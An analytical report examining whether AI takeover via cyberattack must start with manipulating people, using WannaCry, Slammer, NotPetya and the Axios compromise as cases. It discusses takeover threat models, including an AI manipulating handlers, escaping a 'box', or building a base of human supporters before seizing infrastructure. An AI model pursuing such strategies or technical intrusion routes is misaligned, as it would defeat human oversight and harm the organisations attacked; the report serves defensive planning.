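# Cyberattacks that deceived no one, and whether an AI takeover must begin with persuasion

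## What it means for an attack to deceive no one

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, steal from or damage a computer system without its owner's permission. Some attackers deceive or manipulate people into giving them access or information, which security specialists call social engineering. For example, they send an email that looks like a colleague's, or phone a help desk and pose as an employee who has forgotten a password. Other attackers target the machines instead. They look for a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, and take advantage of it with code or input called an exploit.

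Which of these routes an attacker needs has become a question about artificial intelligence as well. In an AI takeover, an AI system, or several, would gain decisive and lasting power against the will of the people it should serve. Some accounts of how that could happen start with a human being whom the system wins over: an employee who clicks, a clerk who resets a password, a recruit who runs errands for it. Taken to its limit, the idea becomes a universal claim, namely that every cyber path to AI takeover begins with the deception or manipulation of a person. (A cyber path is one that runs through breaking into computers.)

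Much defensive planning depends on whether that is true. If it is, an AI developer or a government can block every cyber path with measures that guard people, such as training staff, checking odd requests through a second channel, and limiting who may talk to a powerful system. If it is false, these measures still stop some attacks but leave other paths open, and anyone who relied on them alone would not know it.

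### How an intrusion proceeds

Initial access is the step in which an attacker first gets into a system or network, even if they reach only one web server or office laptop. They may exploit a flaw in an exposed service, meaning a server, device or program that anyone on the internet can reach. They may use a credential, meaning a password, key or token that the system accepts as proof of the right to enter. Or they may try phishing, which CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines as posing as a trustworthy colleague, acquaintance or organisation to get information or access from the victim.

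MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, lists eleven techniques for initial access. Phishing is the only one it defines as social engineering. The others include exploiting an internet-facing program, logging in with a factory-set password, tampering with a product before it reaches the buyer, and joining a target's wireless network from nearby. Several of these can also involve deception (a stolen password may come from a phishing email), and the list doesn't measure how often attackers use each technique. But it does show that MITRE doesn't treat deception as a necessary part of an intrusion.

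After gaining a foothold, attackers spread from the first compromised machine to others in the same network, which is called lateral movement. They head for the machines that control other machines. Ransomware groups, for example, lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), which draws on the firm's own investigations of break-ins, describes these groups targeting the systems that manage user identities, virtual machines and backups, so that the victim cannot recover without paying. The effect, or what the attacker came for, is locked data in these attacks and theft, sabotage or quiet surveillance in others. A worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine, can go through all of these steps without anyone steering it.

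### Always first, usually first, or needed somewhere

People who say that attackers "go through humans" can mean three quite different things, and different evidence bears on each.

The strictest version of the claim is that persuasion always comes first. A single well-documented intrusion that began without persuasion shows that intrusions in general do not require it. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so extending this conclusion to one requires assuming that an AI system could get in by the same means as a human attacker or a human-made worm. Break-ins by AI systems are therefore stronger evidence than break-ins by people.

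A weaker claim is that persuasion usually comes first. No single case can settle this, because it depends on how often persuasion comes first across many attacks. Even if the claim is true, it should reassure defenders less than it seems to. The share of past intrusions that began with persuasion reflects what attackers chose to do, and an attacker who meets a well-trained workforce can choose another method.

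The last reading allows that an attacker may get in by purely technical means, but holds that they will have to persuade someone at some point, perhaps to move money or to keep a suspicious engineer from shutting the system down. A technical first step is not enough to refute this. A counterexample would have to be a whole attack, from start to finish, whose success never depended on a person's false belief. If the claim held, defenders would still have a chance to stop the attack when the attacker tried to persuade someone, but the attacker would already be inside, and the defenders would not know in advance whom the attacker would approach.

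### What the authorities actually claim

Kevin Mitnick, a convicted hacker, is the most famous advocate of breaking into systems by manipulating people. In *the testimony of an ex-hacker*, he told a US Senate committee in March 2000 that manipulating somebody over the phone was his "first line of attack", and that it worked so well that he rarely had to try a technical one. When Senator Joseph Lieberman asked whether most hacking was done this way, Mitnick answered that most of his own was, but that he thought most of the hacking "out there" exploited weaknesses in operating systems and applications, since anybody with a modem could download ready-made exploits. He made a stronger claim in Accountancy Age's *The hacker's tale*, an interview about his book on social engineering: "The weakest link in any security chain is always human." Even if that is true, an attack need not begin with people,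 because an attacker can choose to break a stronger link.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2000) wrote the line people still repeat, "Only amateurs attack machines; professionals target people." The line ends a forecast that attacks on how humans assign meaning to content would soon be more serious than attacks on the logic of computers. Schneier accepted that attacks on computer logic worked. He traced nearly every security alert of the preceding decade to them, and thought it would be a lie to say that anyone knew how to protect against them.

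Official advice comes closer to a flat statistical claim. CISA's *Shields Up*, a page of guidance for families, states that "More than 90% of successful cyber-attacks start with a phishing email", but gives no source. That is hard to reconcile with Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, where exploited vulnerabilities are the most common way in. CISA's *Protect Government Services with Phishing Training* makes a weaker claim, "Most online attacks begin with a single click", but neither figure beside it supports "most". One is a count of crime complaints, and the other is that phishing played a part in 43% of public-sector breaches. Both pages are meant to make people careful with their email, and it would be unfair to read them as research. Still, both claims are only about most attacks, and neither page rules out attacks that start another way.

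Writers on AI risk have mostly claimed that advanced AI would be able to manipulate people. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said of such systems that "They will be able to manipulate people" when explaining how they might avoid being switched off, as Fortune (2023) reported. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that "Human beings are not secure systems" from his book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom was discussing a proposal to keep an AI in a "box", where it would have no direct access to the outside world and would only answer its handlers' questions. The handlers are then the obvious way out, because the designers have tried to close all the others. The remark is a good reason to distrust human gatekeepers, but it has no bearing on an AI system that already has a network connection.

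*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a late-2025 post on an AI-risk forum, describes a strategy that puts persuasion first: "build a memetic/political cocoon first, pursue physical power later". The AI gathers a broad base of human supporters before it risks anything overt. The post limits this to a period in which AI systems can sway beliefs but cannot yet seize infrastructure safely. It calls the whole argument "very uncertain" and concedes that the argument loses much of its force if quicker routes exist and many groups can build systems able to take them. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could take over a nation through human proxies, as dictators have done, but its author does not expect this to happen, writing "I imagine there are far quicker paths". Persuasion might therefore be enough for a takeover without being necessary, and the claim that a takeover must begin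 with persuasion requires it to be necessary.

None of these people defends the strict universal claim. Readers arrive at it by dropping the qualifications these people attach, which is easy to do with slogans as catchy as Mitnick's and Schneier's.

### A test for deception, and four classes of entry

To check the claim against real attacks, this report counts an entry as deceptive if the attacker led a person to believe something false and got in because that person acted on the belief. An entry does not count as deceptive if the attacker's phishing email went unread and the attacker came in through a flawed server instead. Technical access is initial access that an attacker gains without leading any person to believe something false.

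Entries sort into four classes by what people did:

- No person acts at all. An attacker sends hostile input to a mail server at night, and the server gives up control with nobody at the keyboard.
- A person acts routinely, and the attacker never addresses them. An office installs its regular software update, into which an attacker has slipped malicious code.
- A person was careless earlier. A company leaves a server unpatched for months after the maker has issued a fix, or an employee leaves a password in a public file.
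- The attacker deceives a person. Mitnick phoned Motorola on his walk home from work and talked an employee into sending him the source code for one of its phones.

The purest examples of entry without human action use a zero-day, a vulnerability that someone attacks before the software's maker has issued a fix, because the victim has not even neglected an update. A zero-click exploit takes over a device, such as a phone, without any action by its user. MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018) also covers attacks on the network devices at the edge of an organisation, many of which cannot run strong defensive software.

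Routine action is the class most open to dispute. An office that installs a poisoned update falsely believes that the update is clean. The case for calling this technical access is that the attacker did not talk anyone into that belief or into installing the update, which the staff would have done that day anyway. This is a supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker reaches a target by first altering software or a service that the target trusts. MITRE similarly has a separate entry for attacks that catch a user "over the normal course of browsing". If the attacker sends the user a message to lure them to the page, the case becomes one of deception. Some readers will still regard a poisoned update as a lie, and they have a point, so the argument against the universal claim is safer when it rests on entries in which nobody acted.

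People often confuse carelessness with deception because both involve human failings. But when an administrator puts off a patch, the attacker has not led them to believe anything and may not have picked the target yet. The remedies also differ, since training people to spot fake emails does not fix an unpatched server. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of flaws known to be under attack, down from 38% the year before. A broad count of human involvement can make deception look more common than it is. Verizon found a "human element" in 62% of breaches, but phishing accounted for 16% and pretexting (an invented story that wins the victim's trust) for another 6%.

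Whether an attack using stolen credentials was deceptive depends on how the credentials were obtained. If the attacker used a factory-set password that nobody had changed, the cause was carelessness. If the password came from a phishing email, the entry was deceptive, even if a different group sent the email. Such hand-offs are common. Mandiant describes groups that specialise in gaining first footholds, which they may do with fake browser updates, and reports that the median time before a second group has access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A ransomware crew that takes over a foothold gained through a fake update relies on deception to enter the network, even though it deceived no one itself.

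Coercion also differs from deception, since a blackmailed administrator who opens a system knows what she is doing and why. AI-risk writing tends to blur this distinction. In the first sense given in *Hacking humans*, an AI "hacking" a person means that it "convinces/tricks/forces" them to do something specific. Strictly applied, the test counts only the tricking as deception. A break-in by blackmail would still be a poor counterexample to the universal claim, because that claim also covers manipulation. A convincing counterexample must therefore involve no threats, bribes or lies.

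Attackers also feed false input to software, and engineers naturally say that the software was "fooled". But a server that accepts a forged token has only run a check that the input passed. It has formed no belief that someone could have corrected. Schneier described a case in which falsehoods affected both people and software. In August 2000 someone sent a forged email to the press-release service Internet Wire, announcing that the chief executive of Emulex had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. The service published the release without checking it, and the share price fell from $113 to $43 before the hoax was exposed. The people at Internet Wire were deceived in the full sense, and so were the investors who read the news and sold. But Schneier noted that the heaviest losses fell on people with preprogrammed sell orders, whose software reacted only to the falling price.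 He classed both falsified input to computers and false news for humans as semantic attacks. To assess the universal claim, the two must be separated, because teaching people to be suspicious protects only the humans. Schneier went on to imagine a hoaxer changing the price directly in an exchange's database, which would have triggered the same sell orders without deceiving anyone at Internet Wire.

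## WannaCry: a worm that spread without any user action

On Friday 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Those counts come from the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2018), the UK public spending auditor's report on how the attack affected the National Health Service (NHS) in England. Fortune's *Experts Say It's 'Highly Likely' North Korea Was Behind the WannaCry Ransomware* (2017) put the number of computers above 300,000. Unlike most ransomware, WannaCry was also a worm, so it could spread without any user opening or clicking anything.

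### From the patch to the kill switch

The attack relied on a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a local network. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, according to eSecurity Planet's *Massive Ransomware Outbreak Spreads to 74 Countries*. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited this flaw. Anyone could then download it, and it worked on older versions of Windows, up to Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008, if the owner had not installed the March patch.

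WannaCry's makers combined the public exploit code with otherwise ordinary ransomware. The security firm Symantec thought it "highly likely" that they belonged to a group affiliated with North Korea. Sophos (2017), another security firm, relayed the earliest trace of the outbreak then known, from 07:44 UTC on 12 May, when a computer in south-east Asia tried to contact a web address written into the program. English hospitals began reporting trouble late that morning. By just after 1 pm, four NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals and other services) had reported attacks, and by 4 pm the ransomware had reached 16, according to Digital Health's *WannaCry one year on* (2018).

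A security researcher who goes by the name MalwareTech stopped the outbreak that evening by registering a long, meaningless web address that nobody owned. According to Microsoft's early analysis (2017), each new copy of WannaCry tried to reach that address before doing anything else, and went ahead only if the attempt failed. Otherwise it shut down without locking any files or attacking other computers. McNeil, in *How did the WannaCry ransomworm spread?*, an analysis for the security firm Malwarebytes, says that MalwareTech shut the campaign down "inadvertently". Registering the address did nothing for computers whose files WannaCry had already locked.

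### How a worm finds the next machine

Every device connected directly to the internet has a numerical address. A scanning worm generates addresses at random and sends each one a message that exploits the flaw. Most messages reach no machine, or one without the flaw. When a message reaches a vulnerable machine, it makes that machine run the attacker's code, which installs a copy of the worm. The new copy then starts generating addresses and sending messages too.

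WannaCry could spread without any user action because it attacked a file-sharing service, which answers requests from other computers whether or not anyone is at the screen. McNeil noted that some users arrived at work to find their machines already infected.

WannaCry scanned random internet addresses from each computer it infected, and at the same time tried to spread to the other machines on that computer's local network. This automated lateral movement meant that an organisation with one exposed computer could lose many others that no outsider could have reached directly. The National Audit Office found that organisations with large Windows networks were among the worst affected.

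The technique dates back to the Morris worm of 1988. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002), Staniford, Paxson and Weaver call this worm "the original Internet Worm" and cite it as an early case of malicious code that spread in more than one way.

### What the worm did to the NHS

The National Audit Office found that WannaCry affected at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts. It infected 34 of these and locked staff out of their devices. The other 46 were not infected but reported disruption, often because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution or shared records with a trust that had done so. The worm also infected 603 other NHS organisations, including 595 GP practices.

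NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500, including the follow-up visits that would normally have come after them. At least 139 patients lost an urgent appointment for suspected cancer. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. WannaCry also infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, only 1% of the NHS's stock, but hospitals disconnected more to protect it, and some could not send MRI scans to the doctors who needed them. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients and no stolen data, and the Department of Health told the auditors that no NHS organisation had paid the ransom.

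The attack followed repeated warnings. In 2014 the Department of Health and the Cabinet Office told trusts to plan their move away from Windows XP, an old version that Microsoft was ending support for. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April 2017 asking trusts to install the patch that would have stopped WannaCry. But nobody at national level had a formal way to check whether trusts had complied, and NHS Digital had no power to force them to. It had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

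Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch had been available for two months. The security ratings firm BitSight found a similar pattern elsewhere, with Windows 7 running on 67% of 160,000 affected computers, according to Finextra. Windows XP was a smaller problem but harder to fix. About 5% of the NHS's computers and equipment still used it, and Microsoft issued no XP patch for this flaw until after the attack. Some were MRI scanners with XP built in, which only the manufacturer could update. Hospitals could still have isolated such equipment from the rest of the network. NHS Digital also told the auditors that any organisation, patched or not, could have kept the worm out by managing its internet-facing firewall, which filters incoming traffic.

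Of the four classes of entry set out earlier, WannaCry belongs mostly with carelessness, because somebody should have installed an update or closed a firewall and had not.

### The phishing email that nobody found

The first news reports nevertheless described a deception. The South China Morning Post (2017) carried a Reuters story of 12 May, which said that extortionists had "tricked victims" into opening attachments to spam emails that appeared to contain invoices, job offers and security warnings. Fortune (2017) ran the same account the next day.

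Specialists assumed the same, though more cautiously. On the day of the attack, the security firm Rapid7 (2017) wrote that WannaCry was probably spreading both by phishing and as a worm. Microsoft said it had no evidence of how the attack had started, but listed emails designed to trick users as one of two "highly possible" explanations. The intelligence firm Recorded Future passed on an FBI alert that named phishing or compromised remote-access software as the way in. Reuters' *two to make you cry*, a later piece on how little anyone knew about the worm, reported that most cybersecurity companies blamed phishing.

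McNeil writes that he and his colleagues at Malwarebytes also suspected spam at first and spent the whole weekend searching the company's email records for it without success. IBM scanned more than a billion spam messages for WannaCry and found none, and reported that no other security vendor had found one either. Sophos saw no sign of the Outlook email program in the infections it examined, all of which started in the Windows file-sharing component. The National Audit Office reported that the worm spread through the NHS over the internet and the network linking NHS sites, with no instance of it spreading through NHSmail, the health service's email system.

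McNeil gives two reasons why people wrongly blamed email for WannaCry. Ransomware usually arrived by spam, so the guess would normally have been safe. Also, on the same Friday, criminals were sending large volumes of email carrying a different ransomware, called Jaff. Some people may therefore have been looking at real malicious messages from another attack.

The correction did not reach everyone. At least six days after the outbreak, Management in Practice, a magazine for people who run GP surgeries, wrote that WannaCry had hit the NHS because someone opened an email attachment. Anyone compiling statistics from articles like this one would have counted WannaCry as phishing.

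The failed searches are good evidence against a mass email campaign. Infecting hundreds of thousands of computers by email takes a great many messages, and security firms collect so much spam that they would almost certainly have caught some. The searches are weaker evidence about the first infection, because a single email could have escaped every collection and nobody found the first victim. McNeil admits that he lacked definitive proof, but he inferred from how the exploit worked and from users' reports that the attackers scanned the internet for exposed file-sharing services. The Macau Daily Times reported that analysts at the European Union's cybersecurity agency also thought this likely.

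The gap matters less than it may seem. Even if someone in Asia did open a malicious attachment that morning, the worm would still have entered every later organisation through a flaw, without deceiving anybody there. The attackers would not have needed that person either, because they could have released the worm from any computer they already controlled.

### The arithmetic of worm growth

A worm that needs no human action can spread as fast as infected machines can find others to infect. Staniford and colleagues worked out the consequences using Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001.

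Let N be the number of vulnerable machines on the internet, and *a* the fraction of them that the worm has infected. Let K be the number of new victims that one infected machine finds per unit of time at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still clean. Over a short interval dt, the N*a* infected machines would together find N*a* × K × dt victims. But a fraction *a* of the vulnerable machines they hit already have the worm, so only the remaining 1 − *a* count as new. Dividing by N gives

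d*a*/dt = K*a*(1 − *a*)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics in a population where anyone can infect anyone. Its solution is

*a*(t) = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which the worm has half of the vulnerable machines. Well before T the number of infections grows exponentially and doubles every ln 2 / K. After T it levels off, because most attempts hit machines that the worm already has.

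For a worm that picks addresses at random, K = s × N / 2³². Here s is the number of addresses that an infected machine tries per second, and N / 2³² is the chance that a random address belongs to a vulnerable machine, since the standard internet numbering system has 2³² (about 4.29 billion) possible addresses.

The Slammer worm of 25 January 2003 is a good test of the formula. It attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software through a flaw for which, again, a patch already existed. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, reconstructed its growth from traffic that reached unused parts of the internet. They counted at least 75,000 infected machines, and estimated that each copy tried about 4,000 addresses per second in the early phase. With these figures,

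K = 4,000 × 75,000 / 4.29 billion ≈ 0.070 per second

and the predicted doubling time is 0.693 / 0.070, or about 9.9 seconds. Moore and colleagues measured 8.5 seconds, give or take one.

So the prediction is a little slow, and falls just outside the margin of error. The likeliest reason is that 75,000 is a minimum. With about 88,000 vulnerable machines the formula would give 8.5 seconds exactly, and Moore and colleagues say that the true number was perhaps considerably higher than their count. The scan rate is a rounded average too. (They also state the growth rate as 7 per minute. That agrees with 8.5 seconds if it means doublings per minute. K as defined here would be about 4.9 per minute.)

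The model is less accurate later on. Starting from one machine and doubling every 8.5 seconds, Slammer should have infected 90% of its targets in under three minutes, but it actually passed 90% within ten minutes. Growth slowed because copies on the same networks were competing for the same connections. Together, the infected machines scanned at a peak rate of around 55 million addresses per second, reached after about three minutes. If most of the 75,000 machines were infected by then, each was averaging only about 730 addresses per second.

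Slammer was so fast because its entire attack fitted into one small message that needed no reply. Code Red had to wait for an answer from each address it tried, and the number of infected machines doubled only about every 37 minutes. Staniford and colleagues estimated K at 1.8 per hour in Code Red's first outbreak and 0.7 when the same worm resumed spreading on 1 August, and concluded that owners had patched more than half of the vulnerable servers in between. Since K is proportional to N, every patched machine slows the worm's spread to all the others.

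Slammer spread too fast for anyone to be deceived or to resist. The worm started just before 05:30 UTC on a Saturday, half past midnight in New York, and 43% of its victims were in the United States. Many network operators began blocking its traffic within an hour, but even the earliest acted long after it had infected almost every machine it could. As with WannaCry, nobody ever identified the first infected machine. Slammer is in one way the clearer example of an attack without deception, because it attacked database servers with a single network message and there was nothing for a user to open.

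### What WannaCry could not do

WannaCry's success depended on people neglecting to install a patch that was 59 days old when the attack began. If everyone had installed it promptly, there would have been no outbreak. But prompt patching is rare, and the attackers behind NotPetya could reuse EternalBlue the following month. WannaCry depended on this neglect partly because of its timing. Before 14 March 2017, anyone who held EternalBlue could have used it against machines for which no patch existed. On the usual account, criminals obtained the exploit only because people at the National Security Agency had kept it and then lost it.

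The attackers also had no control over where the worm went. It hit whatever vulnerable machines it found at random addresses, and the National Audit Office says that the NHS was not a specific target. A scanning worm like this is a poor tool for someone who wants to reach one particular system or stay hidden. Slammer carried no harmful program, and the cancelled flights and failed cash machines that followed were side effects of its traffic. But Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) warn in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that a better-designed worm could have stopped scanning once it had infected everything it could and lain dormant on more than 75,000 machines for later use. If it had gone quiet after ten minutes, defenders would probably have needed hours or days to work out that an attack had taken place.

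The attack also earned little money. By the evening of Tuesday 16 May, Sophos had counted 253 payments worth $71,647, or about one payment for every 800 infected computers even on the lower count of infections. Adaptive Security's *WannaCry Ransomware* (2026), a vendor's blog post and not a strong source, puts the final sum at roughly $143,000. Collecting a ransom was the only step that required people to cooperate, and hardly anyone paid the $300 demanded, even though the program unlocked a few files for free to show that it could. The attack had locked computers and caused operations to be cancelled without anyone's consent.

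## NotPetya: entry through a trusted software update

WannaCry could infect only machines that lacked a patch for a known flaw. NotPetya, which struck about six weeks later, on 27 June 2017, also reached fully patched machines. It looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data. It was a supply-chain compromise that entered its first victims' networks through the update system of an accounting program they used for their taxes. It is a hard case for the universal claim because the victims wrongly trusted the update.

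### How the attackers took over the updates

The program, M.E.Doc, comes from the Ukrainian company Intellect Service and exchanges data with the country's tax systems. About 80% of Ukrainian businesses used it, according to *The MeDoc Connection*, an account of the investigation by Cisco's security research group, Talos. Two Cisco specialists arrived in Ukraine two days after the attack, and Intellect Service gave them access to its logs and code.

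The attackers had been preparing for at least ten weeks. They put a backdoor, which is hidden code that lets an outsider control a computer, into a genuine component of M.E.Doc and published it in updates on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. (US prosecutors date the last one to 21 June.) ESET, the security firm that discovered the backdoor, wrote in *Analysis of TeleBots’ cunning backdoor* (2017) that the attackers could hardly have done this without M.E.Doc's source code.

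On each customer's computer, the backdoor collected email passwords and the official registration numbers of the organisations whose accounts M.E.Doc held. Unlike WannaCry's makers, these attackers could use the numbers to identify which organisations they had reached. The backdoor also checked for commands every two minutes at the address of M.E.Doc's update server.

On the morning of 27 June, someone logged in to that server with credentials stolen from an administrator, and had full control of it by 08:59 UTC. From 09:12 the server forwarded its update traffic to an attacker-controlled machine in France, which sent NotPetya back to the customers. The traffic stopped at 12:31. The attackers restored the server's original settings two minutes later, and somebody wiped the French machine that evening. Cisco Talos saw no new organisation infected outside those three hours and twenty minutes.

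By then the customers had been running the backdoor for days or weeks, so nobody in their offices had to do anything on the day of the attack. The earlier updates may also have installed without anyone's approval, since security conference slides by Rascagneres and Maynor (2017) list automatic updating among M.E.Doc's features.

As with WannaCry, early reports blamed email. Cisco Talos had seen no email delivery on the first day, and later suggested that the rumour arose because some of the earliest infected machines also carried Lokibot, an unrelated malicious program that seemed to have arrived by email. The investigators concluded that NotPetya's only source was the M.E.Doc update system.

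### Why patched machines fell too

NotPetya spread from the first infected computer to others on the same network and on any connected networks, but it did not scan the internet for victims as WannaCry had. It either logged in to the next machine with stolen credentials or attacked a flaw with EternalBlue, the exploit that WannaCry had used, or a similar one called EternalRomance. It tried the exploits only if the other methods failed, according to Microsoft's *Advanced Threat Analytics security research network technical analysis* (2017).

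Patching a flaw stops exploits that rely on it, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen an administrator's credentials. A patched computer still has to let administrators log in, and it identifies them by their credentials.

NotPetya found login credentials in the memory of the computers it infected. While someone is logged in, Windows keeps their credentials in memory so it can prove their identity to other machines without asking for the password each time. A program with high enough privileges on that computer can read them. Kelley (2017), in *Petya weren't expecting this*, reported that IBM's analysts had identified NotPetya's tool for this as Mimikatz. According to the trade blog Smarter MSP, Mimikatz was published in 2011 to demonstrate the weakness.

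Suppose an accountant's computer runs M.E.Doc, and the technician who looks after every computer in the office has logged in to it to fix a problem. NotPetya arrives through the backdoor, reads the technician's credentials from memory and presents them to the other computers. They accept the credentials because the technician is entitled to install software there. NotPetya then uses ordinary Windows administration tools to start a copy of itself on each computer, where it may find further credentials in memory. Microsoft warned in *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) that a single infected machine was enough to affect a network. The same day, the security firm NCC Group wrote in its *Live incident blog* that patching alone would not stop the spread.

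NotPetya also reached the Heritage Valley Health System in Pennsylvania. US prosecutors say that it infected the first computer there at 7:23 a.m. local time, about two hours after the attack began in Ukraine, through a connection to another organisation's infected network. It then stole the credentials of Heritage Valley's users and spread to the rest of the system's computers. On this account, nobody at Heritage Valley opened, approved or installed anything to let NotPetya in. The attack affected two hospitals, 60 doctors' offices and 18 other facilities. Staff lost the systems they used for surgery, radiology and cardiology for about a week, and some administrative systems for almost a month.

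### The damage and the Russian officers charged

Kelley counted affected systems in 65 countries within a day. Ukraine's cyber police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in that country alone.

*NotPetya Malware Attack* (Shields, 2024), a student paper that takes its figures from a security company, puts the losses at $870 million for the drugmaker Merck, $400 million for FedEx's delivery company TNT Express, $250 million to $300 million for the Danish shipping company Maersk, and $188 million for the food company Mondelēz. US prosecutors gave the same figure for TNT. They also said that a large American drugmaker, reportedly Merck according to Dark Reading's *Russian Military Officers Unmasked, Indicted for High-Profile Cyberattack Campaigns*, had spent more than $500 million. This is compatible with the $870 million figure, because the prosecutors gave a minimum and counted only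 the cost of responding and recovering.

Craig Williams of Cisco Talos, quoted by the magazine InsideHook, said of NotPetya's speed, "By the second you saw it, your data center was already gone." Maersk recovered partly by luck, because a power cut had taken its office in Ghana offline before the attack and preserved a backup, which the company had to fly out.

The usual estimate of the total damage is $10 billion, which the journalist Andy Greenberg gave in the introduction to his 2018 account of the attack on Maersk. People commonly credit it to the White House. The four company losses above add up to only about $1.7 billion, so most of the total would have to come from other victims. The estimate is better treated as an order of magnitude.

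In October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), accuses four of them of writing parts of NotPetya. These are still only accusations, as the department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* notes, but they fit ESET's conclusion three years earlier that the backdoor was linked to a group it called TeleBots. The prosecutors list TeleBots as one of several names for Unit 74455.

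The attackers did lie to their victims once inside their networks. NotPetya displayed a note demanding $300 in bitcoin, but its makers had no means of restoring the files, so anyone who paid got nothing. The prosecutors call the demand a ruse. However, NotPetya had already encrypted the files by the time a victim could read the note, so the destruction did not depend on anyone believing the note.

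### Whether the update deceived anyone

M.E.Doc's customers belong in the class of routine action, because at most they installed an update as usual. There is a good case that nobody deceived them, since the attackers never prompted them to install it. The customers were also right about where the update came from, because M.E.Doc's own server had sent it. They wrongly thought it was safe, but they had presumably thought this of M.E.Doc's updates for years, and the attackers only had to change the update to make that belief false.

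The first argument for calling the attack deception is that the attackers hid their code in a genuine component so that the whole update would pass as the vendor's work. The plan would have failed if the customers had known what was in it. Someone who slips a false page into a contract deceives the person who signs it, even if the two never meet. Google threat analysts Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) also write, in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, that supply-chain compromise "abuses the inherent trust" people place in their suppliers.

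The comparison with a contract is weaker than it looks, because the signer can read the false page and object to it. Almost nobody reads the code in an update, and an automatic update may install without anyone seeing it. The indictment applies the idea of deception even more broadly, charging the officers with wire fraud partly because they used stolen credentials "to misrepresent their identities" inside the victims' networks. Only computers accepted those credentials, so this isn't deception under the test used here, though it may well be fraud in law.

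The second reading supports the universal claim. If a poisoned update deceives everyone who installs it, then NotPetya began with a deception at each customer, as does every other attack through a supplier. But this reading makes the claim much less useful to defenders, because guarding staff against deception would not have protected M.E.Doc's customers. An accountant trained to distrust strange messages would not have received any, and one who telephoned the vendor to check the update would have been told it was genuine. Even after the attack, executives at the vendor, Intellect Service, told Reuters that they had analysed their updates and that "it is safe", according to the security company Pindrop.

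Distrust of the software itself might have helped. Cisco Talos advised organisations with ties to Ukraine to put programs like M.E.Doc on a separate part of the network, with only the access they needed.

The second reading also fits Heritage Valley poorly. Its first infected computer caught NotPetya over a network connection, so its staff had no false update to trust. Someone defending the strict claim could fairly reply that the attack as a whole began at Intellect Service, and that what matters is whether the attackers deceived a person there.

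### How the attackers first got into the vendor

Neither Cisco Talos nor the US prosecutors explain how the attackers first entered Intellect Service. Investigators established that somebody had stolen an administrator's credentials, but not how. They found a web shell, a small program that lets an intruder control a web server remotely, in a file dated 31 May. Unless that date is false, the web shell cannot have been the original way in, because the attackers had already published their first altered update on 14 April. The server logs for April and May, which might have shown more, were not available.

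There is circumstantial evidence for a deception. The same GRU unit often used phishing, especially against people who ran computer systems. According to the US Department of Justice, the unit entered three Ukrainian electricity companies in 2015 by emailing malicious attachments to their technical staff, and cut off power to more than 225,000 customers that December. In 2016 it got into the State Treasury after an administrator opened an infected spreadsheet and allowed the code inside to run. An administrator at Intellect Service would have been a natural next target.

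But the attackers may not have needed to deceive anyone. Rascagneres and Maynor report that the vendor's web and update servers would have been "trivial" to exploit in several ways. An intruder who got in this way could then have stolen the administrator's credentials, much as NotPetya later did on other machines.

NotPetya is therefore not a safe counterexample to the strict claim, because the public evidence does not show how the GRU got the administrator's credentials. Whether an attack with stolen credentials began with deception depends on how the attacker got them, even when the attacker uses them to poison an update. If the GRU phished the administrator, the attack began with a deception, even for victims who never received a false message. If it exploited a server, the attack deceived nobody on the way in, at least on the first of the two readings.

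### Axios: a maintainer deceived by a false meeting

The first step in another recent supply-chain compromise is known because the person who was deceived described it. Axios is a free JavaScript library that programs use to send and receive data over the web. On 31 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on npm, the public registry from which developers download libraries. Larsen and colleagues attribute the attack to a financially motivated group linked to North Korea.

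The lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, published a post-mortem, and Solar Designer (2026) copied its main passages to a security mailing list in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*. About two weeks before the attack, someone contacted Saayman posing as a company's founder. The attackers had copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding, and they invited Saayman to a Slack workspace with channels full of plausible posts and what he presumes were fake profiles of the company's team and other open-source maintainers. They then held a video meeting with him that several people seemed to attend. During the meeting, he saw a message that something on his system was out of date. He installed what it offered, assuming it was for the meeting software, and this gave the attackers control of his computer and his npm account credentials.

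The poisoned versions were available for about three hours. Users noticed within an hour and reported the problem, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. Another member of the project raised the alarm and contacted npm directly. Larsen and colleagues put normal weekly downloads at more than 100 million for one affected line of releases and 83 million for the other, while Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* gives more than 300 million for Axios as a whole. None of these figures measures how many people installed the poisoned versions.

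Developers who installed Axios during those hours were in much the same position as M.E.Doc customers. The library came from its usual source, and the malicious code ran automatically during installation. The attack still counts as deceptive because it depended on the false belief that led Saayman to install the attackers' program. Guarding people against deception might have stopped it. If Saayman had checked with the real founder through another channel, the attackers would have needed another way to get his credentials, such as a flaw in the software on his computer.

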